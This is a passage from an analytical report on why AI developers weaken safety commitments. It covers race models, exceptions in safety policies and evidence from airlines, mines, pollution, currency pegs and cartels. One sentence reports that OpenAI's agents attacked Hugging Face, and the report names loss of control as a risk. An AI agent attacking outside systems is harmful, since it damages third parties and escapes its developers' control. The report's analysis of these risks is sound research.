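| Anthropic, 2026 | It has no promise to delay its most capable models if the rival is close | Its own judgement of its lead and of rivals' protections |
| OpenAI, 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards | A public announcement and no meaningful increase in overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | It may not adopt the recommended protections | None specified |
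| Meta, 2025 | The added risk of its own model looks smaller | The rival's model offers the same dangerous help |

OpenAI's exception is the strictest of these, because the company has to show that weakening its safeguards does little harm. But each developer makes these judgements about itself. If one weakens its safeguards, the others can cite that as a reason to weaken theirs, even though none of them wanted this at the start.

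Anthropic's policy also has a clause that works in the other direction. If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. Improvements that are easy to adopt may therefore spread between developers, while those that require large sacrifices, especially a long delay, don't.

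### How race models explain the pressure

Economists and AI researchers have built several mathematical models of this kind of race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best known. Each team in the model has a capability level and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level that team chose.

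A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, which ranges from 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses full safety, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The second team can then win by choosing a safety level just below 0.7, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.7. It would get only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if it let the leader win, so it cuts its safety and overtakes the leader.

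The leader can avoid this only by doing less safety work itself. If it chooses 0.5, its score is 0.3, and the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win. That would bring it less than 0.2, no better than the 0.2 it gets from letting the leader win. In general, the leader's highest sustainable safety level is:

s = Δ / e

Δ is the leader's lead in capability, and s, its safety level, can't exceed 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With a lead of 0.6 at the same enmity, it could choose full safety.

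This is close to the reasoning in Anthropic's new policy, in which the company promises caution only while it has a significant lead. But the formula also includes enmity. If the two teams in the example minded each other's success half as much, the leader could choose full safety with the same lead of 0.3. So a developer that says its lead is too small for it to slow down also reveals how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be.

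Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams, more enmity and more information can each make a disaster more likely. Information can do this because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it has to cut to win. In their model, capability is a matter of luck and money isn't a factor, so no team can run out of cash.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by McKay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models developers who pay for compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When developers are alike, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if performance grows faster than safety as developers spend more. Roughly, the higher price leads every developer to buy less compute, which in that case reduces performance more than safety.

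They also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because that developer no longer has to fear its rivals. Subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than the others often makes things worse, since it can intensify the race. This matters for Anthropic's fundraising because money might let a careful company get far enough ahead to slow down, but a smaller advantage could make everyone hurry. The model includes a price for compute but no lenders, debts or dates when the cash runs out.

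*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises two other models from 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed pool of resources, so the industry can't raise more money, and show that more of the pool goes to speed when more developers share it. Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that choose how quickly to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The companies can go on racing forever only if the risk is low. Slowing down together is harder when they can hide what their AI models can do. Gan mentions no role for finance when summarising Fudenberg and Koh's model.

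### How much a month is worth in a race

Gan built a model to examine why developers would race so fast if they know it is dangerous. In it, three companies start with AI that can automate the engineering work behind new AI models, and they race to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each chooses how much of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI reaches each new level of capability.

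A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them. If there is none, one company wins a large commercial prize, and the chance of winning is greater for those that arrive earlier. A company accepts another month of delay only if:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

V is how much the extra month reduces the total danger. N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ is how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain.

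With Gan's figures (N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a single rule binding all three companies, the extra month would be worth taking if it reduced the danger by 0.25%, because no company would lose ground to another. Of the 8-point difference, 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize, and the other half point arises because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

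| Situation | Compute spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, no advantage from arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

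If arriving early brought no advantage, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, almost as far as under a common rule. This seems to support the view that rivals are the limit, but how strongly depends on which change Gan makes first. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates, removing the advantage of arriving early closes only about 39% of the gap between racing and a common rule. The average over both orders is about 65%.

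The figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the companies would spend half of their compute on capability. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, but it doesn't prove that competition is that strong.

Even with this value of κ, a short delay only slightly lowers a company's chance of winning the prize. If three equal companies each have a 33.3% chance and one of them arrives two weeks late, its chance falls to 32.6%. A delay of six weeks reduces it to 31.1%, six months to 24.2% and a year to 16.9%. This fits what happened in 2026, when developers accepted pauses of a few weeks without agreeing to slow down together. It also suggests that a developer exaggerates if it says competition rules out any delay.

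A company that slows down alone loses much more if it slows all the way to the pace of the common rule. If its rivals kept racing, it would arrive 51 months after them, and its chance of the prize would fall to about 1%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61%, since its own models would no longer add much danger. Everyone would share that benefit, but the company would bear nearly all of the loss. Gan finds that rivals also slow down somewhat if one company restrains itself enough, so the actual benefit would be larger.

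The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Nvidia and five leading AI developers signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed or set penalties. Gan thinks it won't slow the race because each company gains as much as before from hurrying. When every company in the model must devote 25% of its compute to safety, the companies offset part of the benefit by also putting more into capability, and the chance of catastrophe remains 54%.

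Gan's model leaves out almost all finance. The companies earn nothing from customers during the race, can't go bankrupt or lose a supplier, and double their compute every six months whatever they do. In reality, a company that fell behind might raise less money and buy fewer chips, so delay would hurt it more than in the model. A company with loyal customers might earn enough from its existing AI models to wait longer.

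All of the models that Gan and others have built leave out most of the other limits that might explain why a safety position ends. They can show that rivalry would be enough to end one if money never ran out, but not that rivalry matters more than money when a developer can run out of it.

### A choice or a constraint

Critics reply that developers who say they can't slow down alone are choosing not to, since they could accept a smaller share of the market, and some have enough money to do so for years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei said so, and was preparing to sell shares with talk of a $30 trillion market. He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and that regulation can change what companies find profitable.

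AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* made the related complaint, before most of these events, that people worried about extinction from AI had historically dismissed the idea of slowing it down, although not building a dangerous machine seems an obvious option. If everyone assumes restraint is hopeless, nobody tries it, and the lack of examples seems to confirm the assumption.

Whether slowing down alone makes sense depends partly on how dangerous a developer thinks the race is. In an invented example, two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 70% chance. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both go slowly, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing.

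| Chance of catastrophe if one races / both race | Both slow | Race while the other slows | Slow while the other races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 40% | 47.5 | 52.5 | 22.5 | 30 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 40% / 60% | 47.5 | 42 | 18 | 20 | Do what the other does |
| 40% / 80% | 47.5 | 42 | 18 | 10 | Slow down, whatever the other does |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, each developer would willingly slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, so inspections might be enough. In the third, a purely selfish developer would slow down even if its rival didn't. A company that calls the race extremely dangerous but says it must keep racing needs to explain which row it believes it is in.

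The kind of danger also matters. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so one company's restraint achieves little if a rival's model is just as capable and easier to misuse. Anthropic used this reasoning in its old exception, where it described the extra risk from its own models as small in such a case. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, every system adds a chance of disaster, so a company that slows down removes some of the danger whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because of how OpenAI had trained and contained them, and another company's carelessness doesn't make such an attack less harmful.

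The claim that a safety position no longer serves its purpose once rivals catch up is much stronger for restrictions on release than for pauses in training, but developers tend to apply it to both.

Williams and Freund also argue that pausing alone would be a believable signal that a company considered the risks serious, because it would be so expensive, and that it might persuade governments to act. They agree with Anthropic that the competitive problem is real, and they think it is more honest to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it had by early 2026. Amodei partly answered this criticism in his September and November essays, which called for binding rules.

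Defenders of staying in the race say that a developer needs to be at the frontier to have any influence. This is part of Amodei's case for a "race to the top", though he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that gave up its lead for safety and fell far behind would have weaker models to study, and governments might pay less attention to its warnings, so it might lose its ability to make anyone else safe.

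Amodei weakens this argument in a footnote, saying that a company that isn't leading still has some of this influence. If so, being overtaken reduces the value of a safety position without destroying it. Organisations outside the race can also have influence. Anthropic designed its first safety policy in the spirit of a framework from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and doesn't sell any. Similar policies have since spread to about a dozen companies and influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. But METR's idea might have spread more slowly if no leading developer had adopted it first.

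The influence argument is also hard to disprove. A company can use it to justify nearly any release, since each one helps it stay ahead, and it never has to say how much influence it gained. Anthropic's policy at least sets a condition by committing the company to caution while it has a significant lead, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant. It could tell investors that it leads the market and still conclude that its rivals are too close for it to wait.

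Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is some evidence against the strictest version of the view that rivals' progress is the limit. Two months earlier, by some measures, customers had begun to spend more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's, so the company wasn't simply using up a comfortable lead. It delayed even though it hadn't promised to in that position, but the delay was short enough to do it little harm.

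## What firms in other industries do to safety when money is short

An AI developer's money troubles and its fear of rivals usually grow together, so it is hard to tell from its own history which of the two makes it less careful. Airlines, factories, mines and supermarkets have much longer records, which economists have used to study events that changed a firm's finances or its market but not both. If AI developers behave like these firms, each view of what limits them predicts something different.

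| If the main limit is | Safety should get worse when |
|---|---|
| Money | A firm has less cash, even if its market hasn't changed |
| Capacity, such as compute | Business is booming, so safety work takes time and equipment away from production |
| Investors' patience | A firm goes public or risks missing an earnings target |
| Rivals | Competition increases, even if the firm has plenty of money |

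### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accidents of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) a year earlier. When an airline's margin was one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher, its expected accident rate was 7.4% lower. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

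Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, even if profit itself had no effect on safety. To check this, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, and the link between profit and safety became stronger. The study's main weakness is that an airline's management can change over thirty years, and no outside event in the study raised some airlines' profits while leaving others alone.

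Smaller airlines seem to account for most of the effect. Among them, the same increase in margin was associated with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents, while Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines. Accidents were too rare for this difference to be certain. It is clearer in reports of less serious incidents, but careful airlines may report more of their incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the US aviation regulator may watch them more closely. If the first explanation is right, a shortage of money should matter little at Google or Meta. The second is less reassuring, because regulators watch AI developers much less closely than they watch airlines.

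### Workplace injuries and cash

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) provides stronger evidence that money itself matters. Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from 25,380 US workplaces with the finances of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for the years 2002 to 2009. On average, about 4.1 workers in 100 were injured each year. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year, or about 0.2 more per 100 workers.

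Debt predicted later injuries, but injuries didn't predict later debt, so the cost of accidents probably didn't make companies borrow. Still, companies choose how much to borrow, and some other change might have raised both debt and injuries. A company's cash holdings also stopped predicting injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

They therefore looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The percentages below are their estimates for a one-standard-deviation change in a company's annual cash flow, or 14.6% of its assets.

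| Event | Companies affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Nobody knew how much extra cash each company had available |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more with less cash | Injuries at these companies were already following a different trend |
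| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Oil producers, at their workplaces outside the oil business | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 19 companies |

None of the three tests is convincing alone. But the events affected mostly different companies, so any explanation other than money would have to fit all three.

Safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and managers can't readily measure them. Cohn and Wardlaw cite BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 employees in 2005. Managers under pressure to cut costs had decided not to replace a worn valve, and the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed that decision for the explosion.

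Lenders can add to this pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examined companies that had broken the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more say in how a company is run. Injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees increased, which the study attributes to the cost-cutting that lenders demanded. These companies are usually in trouble already, though, so the lenders' effect is hard to isolate. AI developers that lease chips from lenders or borrow to build data centres could face similar demands if their sales fell.

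Filer and Golbe (2003), by contrast, found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that a company can cut safety in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. They also cite Dionne and colleagues (1997), who found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. If that is typical, a shortage of money may do little harm to safety until it becomes severe.

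### Pollution and easier finance

Pollution is in one way a better comparison with AI than workplace injuries, because most of the harm falls on people outside the company. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Xu and Kim (2022) studied the toxic chemicals that US public companies released between 1990 and 2014. They examined what happened after three changes that made it easier for companies to get money: the 2004 tax cut, increases in the value of property that companies could borrow against, and purchases by mutual funds that temporarily raised share prices. Toxic releases fell by 8% to 18%, about 14% on average.

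Regulators were stricter in places where the air already failed national standards, and plants there released about 30% less pollution. Xu and Kim found that companies moved clean-up spending towards these places and cut it elsewhere. Small polluters, which regulators watch less closely, responded most to a shortage of money. So regulation can protect safety spending when cash is tight, but companies may make their cuts where oversight is weaker.

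The main weakness of the pollution research is that its results depend heavily on the statistical method. In *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) repeated one of Xu and Kim's main calculations, which linked pollution to signs of financial difficulty in companies' reports. Companies in difficulty polluted more under every method tested, but the result was statistically significant only under Poisson regression. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw recommend that method for data of this kind, so their replication mostly supports Xu and Kim, though it didn't cover the tests based on the tax cut, property values or mutual funds.

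Another pollution study held up less well. Akey and Appel (2021) had linked an increase in pollution to a court decision about when parent companies are liable for their subsidiaries. When Cohn and colleagues applied Poisson regression to the same data, the estimated effect became a small decrease that could easily have been due to chance.

*Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance* (Gong and Wang, 2023) provides some separate support for the money view. At different times, US states passed laws that made it easier for companies to borrow, which makes it possible to compare companies before and after. Companies cut their toxic emissions when borrowing became easier, especially those that had previously found it hard to borrow. This evidence is useful because Xu and Kim relied on the same 2004 tax cut as Cohn and Wardlaw, so the results of those two papers aren't fully independent.

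Improvements that companies make when money is easy to raise may not last. *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness* (Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman, 2012) examines the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when high share prices made it easier for companies to raise money. Companies that had been short of money temporarily received better social responsibility ratings relative to companies that had always had enough. These ratings may partly reflect what companies announce, so they are weaker evidence than data on injuries or emissions. If AI developers behave the same way, they could drop some of the safety measures they adopted while investors were generous once share prices fall.

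### When business is too good

A firm can also neglect safety because high profits make it reluctant to slow down. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines from 1983 to 2015. A single American mine is too small to affect metal prices, which depend on world markets. A rise in the price of copper therefore works almost like an experiment in which copper mines suddenly have more to gain from each hour of work.

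When the price of the metal a mine produced rose by 1%, the mine had about 0.15% more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker. At that rate, a 50% price increase would mean about 6% more injuries and illnesses per worker. When prices rose, government inspectors also found more violations of safety rules, including ones they blamed on the employer's negligence or deliberate choice.

Charles and colleagues explain this with a model in which the number of accidents, A, depends on output q, safety training T and safety equipment E. A change in the price p affects accidents in three ways:

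dA/dp = (∂A/∂q)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂T)(dT/dq)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂E)(dE/dp)

Higher prices affect mine injuries in three ways. Mines produce more, which causes more accidents. Miners also spend more time digging and less time training, which raises injuries further. But mines can afford better equipment, which reduces injuries. Since injuries rose with prices, the harm from extra production and lost training must have outweighed the benefit of better equipment.

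Many mines belonged to companies that also mined other metals. If a company owned a gold mine and a copper mine, a higher gold price gave it more money to spend on the copper mine, but didn't make copper more profitable to dig. In such cases, injuries fell at the mine whose metal had not risen in price. So a shortage of money makes mines more dangerous, but a boom in a mine's own market increases injuries by more than the extra money reduces them.

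This fits the argument that compute is the limit better than the argument that money is. A developer can buy some kinds of safety, such as more secure servers, much as a mine buys equipment. Other kinds use chips, researchers or months that would otherwise earn revenue. Almost all of the cost of a delay is this lost revenue, so delays become more expensive as business improves. A delay that cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue would have cost about $0.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.7 billion in the third.

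Mining companies, however, have a special reason to hurry, because high metal prices may not last. An AI developer that expects demand to keep growing can expect to earn much of the money later, unless it fears that a rival will take the customers first.

### Earnings targets and stock market listings

Investors judge a listed company partly by whether its profits match analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injury rates were higher at companies that barely met these forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Charles and colleagues, discussing this result, suggest that managers speed up production to reach the target. A lack of money can't easily explain the pattern, because companies that missed their forecasts presumably had less money. But some companies may have barely met their forecasts because they were already working at full speed for other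 reasons.

Madsen found something similar at 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University, which was behind the study. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. This complicates Rose's finding, because if money is what matters, the least profitable airlines should be the most dangerous. Perhaps managers and regulators pay more attention to safety after very bad results. Madsen doesn't think managers consciously cut safety to reach a target.

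These two studies suggest that the risk for AI developers is greatest when a target is just within reach. Anthropic's managers, for example, would have most reason to hurry when sales were slightly below the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. Sharma's proposed test, whether the authority to pause survives a missed revenue target, may come too late, because a company that has clearly missed its target has less to gain from cutting corners.

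Researchers disagree about whether going public makes a company less safe. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) compared listed companies with similar private ones and found fewer injuries at the listed companies. It reports a difference of about 8% in the simple averages, before any adjustment for the kind of company. Journalists and regulators pay more attention to listed companies, and when local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones.

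Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, reached the opposite conclusion about US coal mines. Safety was worse under listed owners, mainly at mines where productivity rose most. A listing can bring both closer scrutiny and more pressure to produce, and in the coal mines the pressure seems to have had the stronger effect. Companies choose whether to list, so neither study can completely separate the effect of listing from existing differences between companies that list and those that don't. Anthropic already attracted a great deal of press attention as a private company, so its listing may have added more pressure than scrutiny, although its prospectus did reveal a training delay.

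Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, came closer to an experiment. Some companies that apply to list their shares withdraw because the stock market falls, and Bernstein used these market movements to compare US companies that listed with those that stayed private. After listing, the quality of companies' own inventions declined and skilled inventors left, although the companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside. The study measured patents, not safety, but a developer whose safety position depends on a few senior researchers could also lose them after listing, even if no investor objected to the position.

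### Competition when money isn't short

The records behind the US consumer price index show when products are missing from supermarket shelves, and two studies used them to examine the effects of debt and competition. *Running on Empty?* (Matsa, 2011) found that supermarkets with heavy debts ran out of products more often, apparently because they were saving cash to pay their lenders. But *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (Matsa, 2011) found that shortages fell by about a third when stores had to compete with Walmart.

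These results support the money view and contradict the prediction that competition makes firms careless. But supermarkets choose how much debt to take on, and Walmart chooses where to open stores, so other differences between places may explain part of the results. An empty shelf also isn't dangerous, and customers notice it at once and can shop elsewhere.

Competition can do more harm when customers want lower standards. In New York State, private garages test cars' exhaust emissions, and drivers want their cars to pass. Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and that strict garages lost customers. The researchers couldn't watch the tests, so they had to infer leniency from pass rates, and garages in busy areas may test different kinds of cars. Still, the garages seem to have been lenient because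 they feared losing customers to competitors, not because they were short of money.

The garages are also the closest parallel to developers' argument that a safety position becomes pointless when rivals catch up. Failing a polluting car does nothing for air quality if the driver can get a pass at another garage, just as withholding a dangerous model achieves little once a rival offers the same abilities. An airline's maintenance, by contrast, protects its passengers whatever other airlines do. Most of the research on competition and safety is about protection like the airline's, so it can't test the developers' argument.

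Enforceable rules can limit the damage from competition. The US government largely stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes after 1978, but it kept its safety rules. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards, although aircraft were also becoming safer, which could have hidden a small effect. Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and thinks market failures leave little difference in safety between the main airlines.

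AI customers would leave a developer whose model deleted their files, so competition should make models more reliable. But few would notice weaker protection against model theft, and many would welcome an earlier release. The research therefore supports the rivals view for delays and for protections that mainly benefit people other than customers, but not for safety in general.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

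The prediction about money has the most support of the four, but the effects are fairly small. In most of the studies, a typical change in a firm's finances raised or lowered accidents, injuries or pollution by 5% to 20%. These firms trimmed their safety spending but seldom abandoned it. AI developers could trim testing or security in the same way, and outsiders might not notice. But a company either refuses a customer or doesn't, so we can learn little from these studies about how severe a shortage would have to be before a company stopped refusing.

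A very rich developer might hardly respond to a change in cash flow. The typical change in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample was 14.6% of a company's assets, and it altered injuries by only about a tenth. For a company with Anthropic's roughly $250 billion in cash, a change that large would be at least $36 billion a year, or more than half of its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI looks more like the firms that were sensitive to cash flow, since it is using up cash quickly and has struggled to raise more.

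The harms in these studies were also much more common than the ones AI developers worry about most. Rose had data on 726 airline-years and nearly 1,000 accidents, which was still too little to say for certain whether large and small airlines differed. Observing five frontier developers for five years would provide only 25 developer-years, and people don't agree on what should count as an AI accident.

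Firms that cut safety in these industries often lose money as a result fairly soon. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury costs a company about $99,000 through higher wages, lost production and other expenses. An AI developer that weakens its tests for dangerous capabilities may see no harm for years, so it has less reason to reverse the cut. The harm may also fall mostly on people outside the company. For air pollution, Xu and Kim cite a government estimate that the public loses $60 for each dollar a company saves on clean-up.

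Rapid growth makes the comparison even harder. Cohn and Wardlaw warn that a fast-growing company may use up its cash and also have more injuries because its workers are inexperienced or overloaded. They could compare such companies with slower-growing ones, but nearly all leading AI developers are growing quickly. If a company growing as fast as Anthropic had more safety failures, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it lacked money or experienced people. More money would help with the first problem but could worsen the second by paying for even faster hiring.

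## How long currency pegs, cartels and embattled governments hold out

Economists and political scientists can usually date the end of a fixed exchange rate, a price-fixing agreement or a government under pressure, so these cases offer evidence of when a difficult commitment ends altogether.

Some researchers think a commitment lasts until whatever supports it runs out. Others think it can end much earlier, because people who expect it to fail protect themselves in ways that make it fail. If the same happens to AI developers, dividing a company's spare cash or staff by its monthly losses will overstate how long it can hold a safety position.

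### Why speculators attack a currency early

A government that pegs its currency promises to exchange it for a foreign one, such as the dollar, at a fixed rate. Its central bank needs reserves of foreign currency to keep that promise. Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, observed that these reserves usually decline gradually until speculators suddenly buy the rest, "generally well before" the reserves would otherwise have run out. He explains why well-informed investors would do this without panicking.

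This invented example follows the version of the model in *The Logic of Currency Crises* (Obstfeld 1994). People in a country hold local money worth $100 billion. The central bank has $40 billion of foreign reserves and has lent $60 billion at home, mostly to the government.

1. The central bank increases its lending by 10% a year to cover the government's deficit. People don't want to hold more than $100 billion of local money, so they exchange the extra for dollars, and the reserves shrink. At this rate the reserves would reach zero after 5.1 years.
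2. Once the peg fails, the currency will lose value at 10% a year. Local money will then be less attractive, and people will want to hold only $81.9 billion of it.
3. At the moment the peg fails, people therefore want to exchange $18.1 billion all at once. As soon as the reserves have fallen to that amount, after 3.1 years, speculators buy all of them and the peg is over.

The date of the attack is:

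T = ln(M/C)/μ − η

M is the money people hold while the peg lasts, C is the central bank's lending at the start, and μ is the yearly growth of that lending. The last term, η, measures how strongly people cut their money holdings when interest rates rise. The first term gives the date when the reserves would have run out without an attack. Because η is 2 in the example, the attack comes two years before that date.

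Speculators have no reason to attack sooner. If they bought all the reserves after two years, the currency would rise once it floated, and they would lose about 10%. If they waited until the fourth year, they would gain about 9% overnight, so each would try to buy a day before the others. This competition makes the attack happen earlier, at the point where nobody makes a sudden gain or loss.

| Yearly growth of lending | Reserves would run out after | Attack comes after | Reserves left when it comes |
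|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2 years | 8.2 years | $9.5 billion |
| 10% | 5.1 years | 3.1 years | $18.1 billion |
| 20% | 2.6 years | 0.6 years | $33.0 billion |

Feenstra and Taylor explain in their economics textbook that faster growth in lending makes a peg collapse sooner and increases the reserves lost in the collapse. A government with the worst policies can therefore lose its peg while it still has large reserves.

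The same reasoning shortens the life of a safety position if some of the developer's support could disappear all at once. With slack S, monthly drain d and an amount A that would go suddenly, the position lasts:

T = (S − A)/d

The hypothetical developer at the start of the report could spare 100 senior researchers and lost 20 a month, so its delay lasted five months. Suppose another 40 would resign together as soon as they expected the company to fall behind. The delay would then end after three months, because by that point the company could spare only 40 more people and would lose them all at once. OpenAI came close to this kind of run in November 2023, when almost all of its staff signed on to a threat to leave within a single day.

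A developer's cash is the obvious equivalent of a central bank's reserves, but it is harder to drain in a run. A central bank defending a peg must sell its reserves to anyone who asks, while Anthropic doesn't have to refund its shareholders. OpenAI is more exposed because it still has to raise money. Investors who put money in this year usually rely on others to invest next year, and may refuse now if they expect those others to refuse. OpenAI could therefore lose access to new funding while it still had plenty of cash.

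### Governments that give up with reserves to spare

Obstfeld thought Krugman's model explained little about the European currency crises of 1992 and 1993. Rich countries could borrow more reserves. They could also raise interest rates, so investors earned more by holding the currency, or cut public spending. These defences hurt, and Obstfeld argued that a government gives up the peg when it decides keeping it is no longer worth the pain.

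Sweden pegged the krona to a basket of European currencies in May 1991, partly to show that it was ready to join the European Community. By the summer of 1992 it was in recession and its banks were in trouble. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty on closer European union in June, and Finland gave up its peg on September 8. Investors then began selling the krona. Sweden's central bank borrowed reserves and raised its overnight lending rate to 500% a year. After politicians agreed to cut spending, the selling subsided and reserves recovered.

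Two months later, investors attacked again. The central bank sold foreign currency worth more than 160 billion kronor in six days, but this time it raised interest rates much less, and it let the krona float on November 19. Obstfeld thinks the loss of reserves was "a symptom, and not the cause", and that the government had already taken all the pain it could. It also had less to gain from defending the peg, because Britain and Italy had left the European exchange-rate system in September, so abandoning the peg would no longer make Sweden look unusual.

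Investors did not expect the krona's devaluation until shortly before it happened. A German who kept money in one-month krona deposits from June 1991 to December 1992 lost about 0.1% a year, compared with a gain of 9.7% in German marks. If investors had expected a devaluation earlier, they would have demanded much higher interest.

Expectations can also make a sound peg fail. In a simplified version of one of Obstfeld's models, a government owes the equivalent of $100 billion in its own currency, due next year with interest, and lenders want to earn 5% in dollars. If they expect a devaluation that makes dollars 20% more expensive, they demand 26% interest to make up for it.

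| Lenders expect | Debt due if the peg holds | Debt due after a devaluation | Saved by devaluing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peg to hold | $105 billion | $87.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| A devaluation | $126 billion | $105 billion | $21 billion |

Suppose devaluing would also cost the government $20 billion in lost credibility. It keeps the peg if lenders trust it and devalues if they don't, so lenders are right either way. At $25 billion, the government would keep the peg whatever lenders expected, and at $15 billion, it would always devalue. Lenders' expectations decide the outcome only when the loss falls between those extremes. In *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, Obstfeld (1995) argues that high unemployment can start a similar self-fulfilling cycle.

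In *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises*, Krugman (1999) later conceded, "I was wrong; Maury Obstfeld was right." But reserves still seem to matter in poorer countries. In *Explaining the duration of exchange-rate pegs*, Klein and Marion (1997) studied 16 Latin American countries and Jamaica. Two measures helped predict whether a country would devalue in a given month. One was its real exchange rate, which compares its prices with those abroad, and the other was its international liquidity, roughly the foreign money it had available. This suggests that a lack of reserves is most likely to end a commitment when a government can't easily borrow more.

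If developers behave like these governments, OpenAI's cash will be a better guide to how long OpenAI holds out than Anthropic's cash will be for Anthropic. Anthropic could afford a long delay, as Sweden could have borrowed more reserves, but its managers might find the delay too painful to continue. Sweden's second crisis also suggests that one successful defence is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Anthropic has held out against the Pentagon once, but it might not accept the same losses again, especially if other developers had dropped similar restrictions.

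Developers are in one way better placed than governments defending a currency peg. Speculators make money when a peg fails, so they have a reason to attack it. A rival gains customers while a developer delays a release and loses that advantage when the delay ends, so it would rather the delay continued. The developer's own investors and some of its staff have the most reason to end it.

Obstfeld points out that finance ministers have often preferred to blame speculators for crises their own policies caused. A developer can blame its rivals in the same way.

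### How long cartels last

Members of a cartel agree to produce less so that they can all charge more. Each would earn more by secretly selling extra, so they face much the same problem as developers that agree to slow down together.

In the simplest model, n equal companies share the profits of a monopoly. A company that cheats takes the whole profit for one period, and competition then leaves everyone with nothing. Each company keeps the agreement only if:

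δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

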